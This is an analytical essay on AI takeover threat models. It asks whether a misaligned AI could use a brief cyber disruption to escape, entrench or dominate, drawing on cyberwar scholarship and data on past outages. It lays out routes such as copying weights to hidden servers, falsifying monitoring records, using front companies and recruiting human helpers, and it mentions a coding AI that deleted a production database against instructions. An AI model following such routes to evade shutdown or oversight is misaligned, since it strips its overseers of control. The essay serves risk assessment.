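# Whether a misaligned AI needs lasting control or only a temporary window

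## Why temporary cyber effects are thought too weak, and the reply

Cyberwar means attacking computer networks for ends that states usually pursue with armed force. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about how much it can achieve. Some expect it to cripple power grids, banks and armies. Sceptics answer that engineers soon repair most of the damage, so a cyberattack cannot decide a conflict unless soldiers follow it.

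The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because some accounts of how people could lose control of AI involve AI systems breaking into computers. If the sceptics are right about states, it may seem that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could at worst cause a few days of costly disruption. The reply is that an AI does not have to occupy a country or make a government surrender. It might need only a window, meaning the time from its first unauthorised act until defenders remove what it needs to continue. In that time it might put copies of itself where its developer cannot switch them off.

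### Gartzke's argument

The political scientist Erik Gartzke set out the sceptics' case in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He begins by criticising writers on cyberwar for listing what attackers could do while neglecting what they would gain. Pedestrians cross in front of a waiting car, even though the driver could kill them with a tap on the accelerator, because drivers have no reason to do it.

States can gain from force in two ways. They can conquer a place and control its people and resources, or they can coerce an opponent by hurting or threatening it until it gives way. Conquest is impossible by cyberattack alone, because someone has to occupy the territory. Coercion is also difficult, because the target has to believe the threat. The only convincing proof is to reveal the weakness the attacker plans to use, and the target will then fix it. Gartzke calls capabilities like this "use and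 lose" and contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which stayed dangerous after the United States revealed that it had them. He adds that a coercer has to identify itself, because a target can't surrender to an unknown attacker.

Gartzke grants that shutting down power grids or airports could be tremendously costly, but he also expects operators to repair most such damage quickly and at modest expense. The victim can't recover what it lost in the meantime by conceding, so the loss gives it little reason to change its policy. An army that cannot communicate or resupply is easier to beat, but the attacker still needs forces to beat it, just as infantry in the First World War still had to cross the ground after artillery barrages cleared the enemy trenches. In his policy brief *Making Sense of Cyberwar* (Belfer Center, 2014), Gartzke argued that the attacker can either convert the short advantage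 into a long one or bet that the victim will give up, which is a poor bet when the damage is slight or brief. He concluded that cyberattacks mostly help states that are already strong, because those states have the forces to follow up.

Gartzke uses Pearl Harbor as his test case because American officials had been warning of a cyber version of it. In 1941 Japan was short of oil and under an American embargo. Its planners hoped to weaken the American navy for long enough to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia, fortify the western Pacific and present Washington with a fait accompli, since they did not think they could defeat the United States outright. The United States refused to bargain, and Japan lost the war. Gartzke then imagines that the Japanese aircraft had carried "delay bombs" that disabled a ship for hours, days or possibly weeks. Japan would have faced the same war against an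 intact fleet, and he thinks its leaders would almost certainly have preferred not to start it.

The plan fails in this version because the bombs delay the enemy by weeks at most, which is too little time to take and fortify a large part of an ocean. The same bombs might have served an attacker well if the task took only an afternoon. Gartzke allows for this. He writes that the real value of surprise lies in what the attacker does next, including preparing a better defence, and that a soft kill (his term for putting a target out of action temporarily) can also be worthwhile if the attacker permanently weakens the enemy "in some other way".

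The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 fits his account well. It took place during a blackout that President Trump attributed to American expertise, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). The British defence think tank RUSI noted in *Layered Ambiguity* that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had spoken of cyber and space effects that helped to "create a pathway" for the force, though what the cyber units did remains unclear. CyberScoop warned against calling the blackout a pure cyberattack, and SecurityWeek described a mix of cyber and physical means, with little disruption for most residents. Whatever caused the blackout, a short one was enough because troops were already on their way.

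### What the war in Ukraine adds

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the sceptics' view. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the American Joint Chiefs, later said that "for a while, we thought this would be a cyberwar", Lawfare reported. Before the invasion, Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk had predicted in *There Is No Cyber ‘Shock and Awe’*, published by War on the Rocks, that cyber operations would bring Russia marginal gains at best.

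Early evidence from Russia's invasion of Ukraine favoured the view that temporary cyber effects are weak. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion*, Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022) considered whether hacking can replace force, in which case Russia should not have needed a ground invasion, or adds to it, in which case cyberattacks should have misdirected Ukrainian units or immobilised their equipment as the Russians advanced. They found little sign of either. On the day of the invasion, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut broadband in Ukraine and other European countries, and in March another attack reduced the national provider Ukrtelecom to 13 percent of its pre-war connectivity, but they judged the strategic effect of both to be minor. They argue that hacking works for stealing, gathering and spreading information, but that a state that wants its neighbour's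 land still has to invade. Russia also had reasons to leave Ukraine's networks running, because its own troops communicated over them and its spies could listen in.

Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty (2022), in *Goodbye Cyberwar*, describe a more general mechanism, a trilemma in which an attacker can gain speed, intensity or control over the effects only by giving up some of the others. They reviewed ten Russian operations or groups of operations against Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 and found that nine had negligible strategic value or none. The exception was NotPetya, malware that seriously harmed Ukraine's economy in 2017. Its creators lost control of it, and it spread around the world and hit Russian targets too.

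Analysts disagree about why so little happened, which limits how far the case generalises. Kostyuk and Gartzke doubt that Ukrainian defences explain much and point to Russian lethargy, poor preparation and a lack of interest in breaking things. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty call the help Ukraine got from foreign defensive teams a potential game-changer. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, lists Russia's limitations, Ukraine's defence, the circumstances of this war and structural features of cyberspace. If hasty Russian planning was the main cause, the case is evidence about Russia in 2022 but only weakly about other attackers. The trilemma, if it holds, would constrain a wider range of them.

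### Dissent among students of cyber conflict

*The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) argues that sceptics hold cyber operations to too high a standard. Gartzke denies that cyberattacks can be the final arbiter of a conflict, but navies, armies and air forces usually fail that test too. Smeets asks instead what cyber operations add. His best example is Israel's 2007 air raid on a Syrian nuclear reactor. The aircraft had no stealth technology, but they flew in unnoticed because Syria's air defence system displayed a false picture of the sky. The deception only had to last as long as the mission.

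Smeets also thinks cyber operations can work without other forces. An attacker might design the effects to be reversible and lift them when the victim yields, much as governments lift sanctions. He concedes that physical damage is serious but hard to reverse, while effects that stay inside computers are easier to reverse but may be too mild to make the victim yield. His whole argument assumes the attacker is a state with a well-resourced military cyber command, which an AI at the start of an escape does not have.

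Richard Harknett and Smeets went further in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (2020), asking whether Gartzke's thesis is "both correct and misplaced". They suggest that he may be right that states are not fighting or coercing each other over the internet, but still miss that long series of linked operations can shift power without either. They give the example of a state that steals missile-defence designs from contractors in several countries and uses them to jump ahead in its own programme. No single theft has to hurt the victim much, because the thief gains from what it takes. Of the arguments about states, this one is closest to the argument about AI. It has also gained support. Two chapters of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, treat cyber operations as effective when they form linked campaigns or build up access and position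 over time, and as less effective when they are isolated disruptions.

### Weights, compute, agents and shutdown

The reply depends on how AI models are made and run. Developers train a model through a long, expensive computation that produces a file of numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies of the model as their compute (specialised chips and the power to run them) allows. Running a copy costs far less than training the model. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares this with Windows in his blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Microsoft spent a great deal to develop Windows, but a customer can run it on one computer.

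An agent is a model set up to take actions on computers over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Shutting it down means stopping its copies. The developer can do this by ending the program, withdrawing its access to the machines or cutting their power, but these methods only stop copies on machines the developer controls.

### The reply as a chain of premises

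Karnofsky asks whether AIs with roughly human skills could overthrow humanity if they coordinated to do so. The obvious objection is that people would unplug the servers. He agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs but doubts that it would stop a large population of them. His argument is set out as premises below, with one added to connect it to the cyberwar debate.

1. An AI model is software, so it can continue as long as one copy of its weights has somewhere to run.
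2. A fairly modest amount of property and hardware that is safe from shutdown can house a very large number of copies.
3. Those copies can earn money, obtain more compute and recruit people to act for them, so the base grows.
4. A base that keeps growing can in time gain enough allies, robots or weapons to make removal difficult, and perhaps to overpower everyone else.
5. The AI therefore does not have to defeat anyone at the start. It has to secure such a base before defenders stop it.
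6. A short disruption of the people or systems that would stop it can buy the necessary time.

Karnofsky calls the base an "AI headquarters", meaning property the AIs control, where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. He describes several ways they might get one. Human allies might rent the servers and buy the land, so that on paper everything belongs to people. Or the AIs might falsify what a company sees, so that they appear to be working for it while using its data centre for their own ends. He also considers a world with only a few AIs running, where a single one breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself and then earns the money for more. He quotes Carl Shulman, who uses the phrase "dry tinder everywhere" for the computing power that others have left available to take.

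The second premise rests partly on a calculation by Karnofsky. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The compute used for training could then run the model for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. A base with a thousandth of that compute could still run about 300,000. Both of his inputs are very uncertain guesses, and he offers the calculation as a simplified example set around 2036.

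The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which Karnofsky supports with sketches of possible events that he calls speculative. He doesn't estimate how long any step would take. The sixth premise does not come from him. In the Cold Takes essay, the AIs get their headquarters by stealth, fraud, threats or bargaining, and the story does not require a blackout. Anyone using his argument to answer sceptics of cyberwar would therefore need to support that premise from another source.

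### Which of the sceptics' premises apply to an AI

Gartzke and the analysts of Ukraine wrote about states, which have territory to defend and demands to make of each other. Their premises about coercion depend on this, so most of them don't apply to an AI that only has to keep running. Such an AI makes no demands, so it doesn't need to threaten anyone credibly or reveal its identity. Gartzke says that espionage and certain kinds of theft work best when nobody knows who did them, and he regards espionage as by far the most compelling case for the internet changing political conflict. An AI that copies its own weights to an outside machine is doing something much closer to espionage than to war.

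The premise about conquest can be set aside only at the beginning, since no one has to garrison rented servers. But the fourth premise of the reply ends in robots and weapons. An AI would therefore still need the physical force Gartzke requires if it sought dominance over human opposition, and not merely escape from its developer or entrenchment on machines that are hard to clear.

Gartzke's points about repair and follow-up apply to an AI without change. Engineers restore a power grid the same way whoever broke it, and the AI gains only what it gets done during the outage. The alarm that an attack raises may be worse for an AI than for a state. Gartzke notes that attacks bring countermeasures and greater vigilance, as in Estonia after 2007. Japan's government lasted more than three years after enraging the United States. An AI whose copies all sit in one company's data centre might not last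 an hour after its discovery, so a conspicuous disruption could shorten the window it was meant to create.

It is harder to say whether the trilemma applies. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty observe that cyber operations usually take months or years to prepare, but their evidence comes from human teams. Many copies of a capable agent might work faster. They would still face unfamiliar systems that respond in unexpected ways, and they would have more to lose from an attack that got out of hand, since they need electricity and networks themselves. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty make an exception for intelligence gathering and for disruption whose timing and severity do not matter. This exception does not cover a blackout that has to begin on time, hinder the right people and last until the copying is finished. It does cover quiet copying, so the reply is most convincing when the AI's plan depends least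 on disruption.

### The estimates a judge has to make

Neither argument settles a particular scenario, because both leave out the times involved. Someone who has to judge one needs to estimate, in this order:

1. what the AI has to achieve before defenders catch up with it;
2. how long the disruption lasts, and whether it slows the people who would stop the AI or only the general public;
3. how long the AI's own tasks take, from copying itself elsewhere, through securing compute and money, to building robots and industry;
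4. what the disruption costs the AI, which also depends on power and networks;
5. the detection time, which is how long the unauthorised activity goes on before someone able to stop it understands what it is;
6. the containment time, which is how long it then takes to stop the activity, both for copies that defenders can locate and for copies scattered around the world.

The window is the time it takes to detect the AI plus the time it takes to contain it. The AI succeeds if it can finish its tasks within that window, so a disruption helps the AI only to the extent that it lengthens the window by more than it delays those tasks.

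## Deciding what the window is for: escape, entrenchment or dominance

Whether a window is long enough depends on what the AI is trying to do with it. Starting one copy of a model on somebody else's server, for example, is a far smaller job than building an army. In most scenarios, the AI's goal is escape, entrenchment, dominance or some combination of these.

### A test for each goal

An AI has escaped if at least one working copy would keep running after its developer powered down every machine the developer controls. Stolen weights on a disk don't count, because nothing is running yet. An unauthorised copy inside the developer's own data centre doesn't count either, because it would be shut down with everything else. To escape, the AI needs suitable hardware and a host who either agrees to run it or fails to notice it. The AI may not have to arrange this itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus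 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

Entrenchment means keeping copies running, supplied and hard to remove over months or years. An AI has entrenched itself if its copies would still be running, and able to replace the machines they lose, a year after defenders knew it was at large and made its removal a priority. That takes a steady income to pay for hosting, spare copies in places that won't all fail together, and people or false identities to hold the accounts.

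Dominance means being able to defeat or overrule human opposition for good. A dominant AI would still get its way if the world's governments united against it, even if they could try again after failing. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a position strong enough to allow complete world domination. It notes that the strength required changes over time, because a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

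A dominant AI needs physical force, which could mean its own weapons or control of the people who have them, and supplies that opponents cannot cut off. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, came up with a similar list when he and his colleagues studied how an AI might cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he wrote that it would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control key physical systems such as nuclear launch or chemical manufacturing, persuade people to help while it hid its actions for long enough, and survive without human support. An AI that wanted to rule people could drop the first requirement. It could also relax the last, because its subjects could keep the power stations running, but it would still need the other two in some form.

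### How the goals come apart

An AI can escape but fail to survive. A copy on a rented server stops when a payment fails or the owner wipes the machine, and an AI with no income and no second host can't start running again. An escaped AI can also survive for years without coming close to dominance.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. Gruetzemacher places a very capable system that has just become independent, but has no spare infrastructure yet, in the "self-exfiltration window". It is dangerous, but it still depends on machines that defenders can identify. A swarm of unsophisticated agents that copy themselves across cloud services and home devices is difficult to eradicate because it is so widespread. Such a swarm would meet the test for entrenchment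 but not the one for dominance. Gruetzemacher reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that is both capable and deeply embedded, and calls one that is neither a "nuisance rogue".

Some AIs might want only to escape. Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an advanced AI that turns on its creators might only be trying to act more autonomously and protect itself against takeover by more powerful AIs.

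The best evidence that the first steps are easier than the later ones comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies were plausibly able to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR found the agents noticeably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries than at engineering work that is easy to check.

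This finding doesn't show that the agents could have escaped, because a rogue deployment can run entirely on the company's own servers. It is also dated, since METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and companies have released much stronger models since. It should still be useful to ask separately whether an AI can start a rogue deployment, hide it and resist its removal, even as models change.

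### What can defenders not take back?

We can judge which goal an AI has reached partly by what defenders cannot take back from it once the window closes. Unlike Gartzke's attacker, an AI that makes no demands can't gain by getting its victim to give in, so it gains only what it keeps.

The window stays open as long as a working copy of the AI survives, even if defenders have closed the incident in their records. It is therefore safest to ask the question when defenders believe they have finished.

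Suppose an AI starts a copy of itself on a rented server during a blackout. When the power returns, the developer discovers the intrusion, deletes every unauthorised copy in its own data centre and repairs the security hole, but nobody connects the rented server with the incident. The hosting company could switch the server off in a minute, so the copy's only protection is that nobody knows where to look. That may be enough, because the copy can make others and no search can prove that none remain.

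Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it because containment stops the AI from acting freely, but dormant copies can start again once defenders relax their measures. The one remedy Gruetzemacher considers surefire is to leave some or all of the measures in place indefinitely, which could mean keeping networks disconnected. Replacing the network and computing equipment would be almost certain to work. Few governments would accept either remedy to guard against one copy that might not exist. At this stage the AI has escaped, but it does not yet have anything that would survive discovery.

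The AI might instead lease several thousand chips through a front company. It could then run far more copies of itself than on the hidden server, but the cluster would be easier to lose. It would have an address and a large electricity bill, and it would depend on a landlord, a bank and a network provider, any of which could cut it off on learning who the customer is. A court could also set aside the front company's contract.

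AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) argued in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that seizing the cluster it runs on is a losing strategy for an AI that knows a human will come in and correct the problem. But defenders who seize the chips can't undo what the AI has already done with them. It may have sent copies of itself elsewhere, moved money, recruited helpers or worked out how to run on cheaper hardware. A judge should therefore count what the AI produces with the cluster before defenders seize it, and treat the chips as recoverable unless the scenario explains why nobody can reach them.

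A robot factory could eventually supply physical force, but it is hard to hide and harder to move. It also needs grid power and regular deliveries of parts, so defenders can stop it without entering the building. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, production and power supply as things an advanced AI depends on. The AI would need all five to operate on a global scale, though some might be enough to survive locally. A single factory gives it some robots and a little production.

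Defenders could not retake the factory if its robots could defeat anyone who came to close it, or if nobody dared to try. Karnofsky describes the second possibility in Cold Takes. An AI's base might acquire enough destructive potential and enough human allies that people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The full scale of the threat might also stay unclear. Such an AI would be well entrenched but not dominant, just as a small country can deter invasion without ruling its neighbours.

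The assets most useful to an AI for dominance are the easiest to take back while it is still acquiring them. A hidden copy of the AI survives because it is small, but its size also keeps it from overruling anyone. A factory would give the AI more power, but it can't be moved, so people can seize it before it is finished.

### Does a window remove the need for lasting control?

The claim that an AI needs only a temporary window is largely right for escape. Once its copy is running, the AI has to stay hidden, but it doesn't need to control people.

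People can also lose control without an AI gaining any. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that sufficient disruption by AI could by itself cause a loss of control. A society that can no longer keep food in its shops has lost some control in this sense, even if nobody else has gained it. If the harm in a scenario is the disruption itself, it makes no difference whether the AI lasts.

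But an AI that uses a temporary window to escape must then stay hidden indefinitely, and it risks being found every month. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5 percent chance of finding a hidden copy in any given month. The copy has a 54 percent chance of surviving a year (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54) and less than a 5 percent chance of surviving five years (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The AI can improve these odds by spreading faster than defenders find its copies, but then it needs more hosts and more money, and has more opportunities to be noticed.

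Dominance means lasting control, so a temporary window can at most be the start of it. In a LessWrong discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a commenter replying to Vermeer's work argued that an AI in control would not need to hurry. People would probably not regain control once they had lost it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out any plan. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks extinction would take too much work to finish, but it doesn't support the claim that a temporary window is enough, because it assumes the AI already has lasting control.

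Christiano's talk contains a better argument for that claim. He imagines a world in which AI systems already run factories, data centres and investment firms, write most code, monitor one another and would fight any war. Each system behaves well as long as it expects the others to help people stop it if it misbehaves. A shock such as a war could make it harder for humans to detect problems and intervene. Some systems would then defect, which would make a takeover look more likely to succeed, and others would join. The AIs wouldn't need to build robots after escaping, because people would already have put them in charge of the robots.

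So a temporary disruption could lead to lasting control if many AI systems share the same misaligned aims and already operate the economy and the armed forces. Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative, plausible at "tens of percent" but not very likely. He also thought people would probably have been fine if every deep learning system had turned against them in 2023. A scenario that relies on this route should specify how much physical power people have handed to AI before the window opens. If they have handed over little, the AI would still need lasting control later.

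It is also unclear whether an AI that wanted dominance would risk acting in a short window. Christiano thinks capable systems may learn that half-measures are mistakes, because people detect and correct them, and may then either behave well or wait for a chance to do something people can't reverse. Gruetzemacher expects that a system may take significant risks if it knows its developer will soon replace it. An AI facing replacement might therefore settle for escape when a more patient one would do nothing.

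### Comparing the goals with published severity scales

Governments and researchers usually discuss these outcomes as "loss of control", and they grade them by how much harm people suffer and how hard it is to recover. These grades don't closely match an AI's goals.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to cost. From these they derived three grades:

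- Deviation covers limited harm that people can easily contain, such as a coding AI that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

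The boundary between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Scenarios are placed on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity measures how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to stop the AI from causing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way.

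Stix and colleagues had too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes, even though persistence sounds like a measure of entrenchment. Their scale is logarithmic and runs from $1 at zero to $550 trillion at 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62 and a $30 billion event scores about 71 on both axes. An AI that hid for ten years and damaged nothing would score zero for persistence. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy.

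The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses. Stix and colleagues had objected that this phrase left unclear whether a difficult but achievable recovery counted. Under the new definition it does, if it is extremely costly. Gruetzemacher uses this distinction to argue that the extremely costly cases need a response plan, while prevention is the only option for the impossible ones. In Gruetzemacher's account, not all of the impossible cases end in extinction, since some leave people alive but permanently marginalised under AI dominance.

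The table applies both scales to four invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Goal reached | Grade under Stix and colleagues | Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden copy that harms nobody | Escape | Below Deviation, since there is no damage | Fits the wording if nobody can find it, but lacks the severity the report has in mind |
| A $30 billion blackout, after which the developer easily shuts the AI down | None | Bounded, judged by cost | Not loss of control, since regaining it was easy |
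| Copies that survive years of removal efforts costing billions | Entrenchment | Bounded | Extremely costly |
| Permanent AI rule over a surviving humanity | Dominance | Strict, if permanent subjection counts as maximal harm | Impossible |

The hidden copy is hard to place on the second scale because "regaining control" has two meanings. Chin and colleagues observe that writers on the subject usually mean control of the AI itself, and pay less attention to control of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. If nobody can find the copy, people can't regain control of the AI, but they may still run everything else as before. People lose both kinds of control only under dominance. When a writer calls regaining control "impossible" in a scenario, it helps to check which kind they mean.

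### Proving escape and assuming dominance

A writer might describe an AI that uses a regional blackout to copy itself to servers abroad, and show with good evidence that the copying could finish before the power came back. If the writer then says that the copies became rich, designed robots and grew too strong for any army to resist, the evidence about the blackout supports only the escape. The writer still has to explain how the copies paid for their servers, why they survived once defenders knew about them, and where they got physical force that governments could neither destroy nor cut off from supplies.

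Dominance can be much less likely than escape because it requires further steps. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of escaping, an escaped AI has a 20 percent chance of entrenching itself, and an entrenched AI has a 10 percent chance of reaching dominance. The chance of dominance is then 1 percent, a fiftieth of the chance of escape. These figures are made up, and someone who expects AI to be running most factories and weapons by then would raise the last one considerably. But they would have to argue for that figure separately, because the speed at which an AI can copy itself has no bearing on it.

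Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. Vermeer's four requirements are a reason to doubt that an AI could easily exterminate humanity, but they are little help in judging whether one could escape or how much damage it could do afterwards. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, a lower bar than world domination. One case Sotala considers is an AI that acts too early, fails to take over, and kills hundreds of millions of people in the attempt.

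## Estimating how long a cyber disruption lasts

If a misaligned AI disrupts a service to buy time, the length of the disruption limits what it can gain. Published figures for a single attack can differ by a factor of hundreds. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives six hours for the longest outages, while OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives months for the recovery of the companies' computer systems. Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. It helps to separate three durations:

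- Loss of service is the time customers go without electricity, fuel or whatever else the victim supplies.
- Workaround is the time the victim then keeps the service going by makeshift means, such as operating switches by hand.
- Full recovery is the time until the victim has removed the intruder and rebuilt its systems.

An AI that needs a power outage benefits only while service is down, but one hiding in the victim's network may keep its access until the victim has fully recovered, months after customers have stopped noticing problems.

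### Eight disruptions compared

The table covers seven attacks and one accident, a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers in 2024. Companies rarely announce when they became sure an intruder was gone, so the last column shows how long they took to rebuild or replace the affected systems.

| Case | Loss of service | Workaround | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | 1 to 6 hours | Staff operated substations by hand | Months |
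| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | About 75 minutes | Staff restored power by hand | No public figure |
| Maersk (NotPetya), June 2017 | Days for bookings, over a week at some ports | Staff handled about 80 percent of normal volume without their usual systems | About 10 days for the main systems |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Days for some customers, weeks for those who needed new modems | Other connections, for customers who had them | More than a month |
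| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | 5 days, with normal deliveries after 8 | Lorries, stored fuel and one line run by hand | Months |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | About 2 weeks for pharmacy claims, about 4 or more for medical claims | Rival processors, paper claims and advance payments | About 9 months |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Hours to several days | Paper records and handwritten boarding passes | 97 percent of machines within 6 days (there was no intruder) |
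| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | About 5 weeks without making cars | None for car production | Normal production by mid-November |

These are some of the most damaging cases on record, so a typical cyberattack causes a shorter disruption or none.

### Why some outages lasted hours and others weeks

Ukraine's power came back quickly after the 2015 cyberattack because people could still work the grid by hand. SANS and E-ISAC, which investigated the attack, found that 30 substations at one of the three affected companies were disconnected for three hours. The attackers tried to slow the repair by wiping workstations, damaging the equipment that linked control rooms to substations and sabotaging backup power supplies, according to OT Security Notes. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers themselves. Two months later the companies were still running their networks under constraints,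 but their customers had electricity.

A year later the attackers hit a single transmission substation north of Kyiv, and staff again restored power by hand, after about an hour. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents, apparently so that a hurried restoration would cause physical damage. That part of the attack failed. If it had worked, the outage might have lasted until engineers found replacement equipment, which can take months for large transformers.

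Backups mattered more for companies that run on data. NotPetya wiped computers throughout Maersk, a Danish shipping company. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that Maersk had backups of most of its servers but could find only one surviving copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. That copy was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the malware reached it. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. At Change Healthcare, which processes claims for American hospitals and pharmacies, the attack locked the backups too, according to congressional testimony by the chief executive of its parent company. The parent company paid a ransom of $22 million and still had to rebuild much of the system.

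The number of machines that people must physically repair or replace also limits how quickly a disruption can end. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and many could not stay running long enough to download the fix. At 15 minutes each, repairing them all by hand would take over two million hours of work. Most were running again within a week because thousands of organisations repaired their own machines at the same time. The attack on Viasat made many of its satellite modems unusable, and customers had to wait while the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements over about five weeks.

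Managers sometimes cause the longest part of an outage themselves. A ransomware attack locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company stopped the pipeline about an hour after finding the ransom note because it feared the intruders might reach the controls. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, also shut down its own systems to contain an attack. Such caution could help an AI that wanted economic damage, but it could also lead a data centre's owner to switch off the machines the AI is running on.

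Recorded durations from one service are therefore hard to apply to another. A few hours is a reasonable starting estimate for a power cut where staff can restore supply by hand. Days or weeks are more realistic for a company that has lost its main computer systems, and months for a service that needs scarce replacement hardware. A scenario that assumes a month-long blackout should include a reason why staff can't restore power by hand.

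### Stuxnet and the value of a delay

Few of these attackers needed an outage of any particular length, but Stuxnet's makers did want to delay Iran's uranium enrichment. This malware, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some of them broke, while it sent normal readings to the control room.

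Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost nothing to two years. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who had analysed the code, said that year that it had set the programme back by two years. According to the journalist David Sanger, officials in the Obama administration estimated 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, however, used data from international inspectors to argue in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attack. She thought that Stuxnet had at most slowed this growth temporarily, and that it had also taught Iran to protect its plants better.

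The length of the delay depends on what Iran would have done without the attack, so counting broken centrifuges can't settle it. Centrifuges often failed without any sabotage, and technicians could replace them. The inspectors' data are better evidence than officials' private estimates, because the officials had reason to see their own operation as a success. But growth in capacity is compatible with some delay if capacity would have grown faster without the attack. Readers should treat two years as the high end of a disputed range, not as a measured result.

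Stuxnet could keep doing damage because the plant's operators did not know they were under attack. An AI might similarly falsify the records its developer uses to monitor it, and so gain time without causing an outage. But Stuxnet took years to prepare, and its makers tailored it to one plant. Rovner (2021), in *Warfighting in Cyberspace*, explains that attackers can easily lose access to a system, because routine updates, changed settings or even a flood in a server room can shut them out.

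### The power cut in Caracas

The American raid on Caracas in January 2026 needed far less time than the sabotage at Natanz. Accounts of the blackout still disagree about its length and cause. Unnamed American officials said a cyber operation cut power to most of the city for only a few minutes, though some neighbourhoods near the base where troops seized Maduro had no power for three days. The operation also interfered with military radar, which helped the helicopters approach unnoticed.

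Fortune (2026) attributed the blackout to manipulation of the grid's control systems and ruled out bombed transmission towers or cut lines. But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of serious damage to at least three substations, including large bullet holes, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's account. Experts who reviewed the images thought the physical damage could explain the outages without any hacking. SecurityWeek mentioned that military experts had also suggested a graphite bomb, which short-circuits electrical equipment.

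Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that her team in the country never saw a widespread blackout. Power returned within minutes in a few areas, as one would expect after a cyberattack alone, but others were without it for a couple of hours, which fits physical damage better. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, said that cyberattacks are reversible and therefore temporary, and suggested that a cyberattack might have come first to help more missiles get through. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, described a similar sequence in which attackers shut down radar and power, then damage equipment so that nobody can restore the grid quickly.

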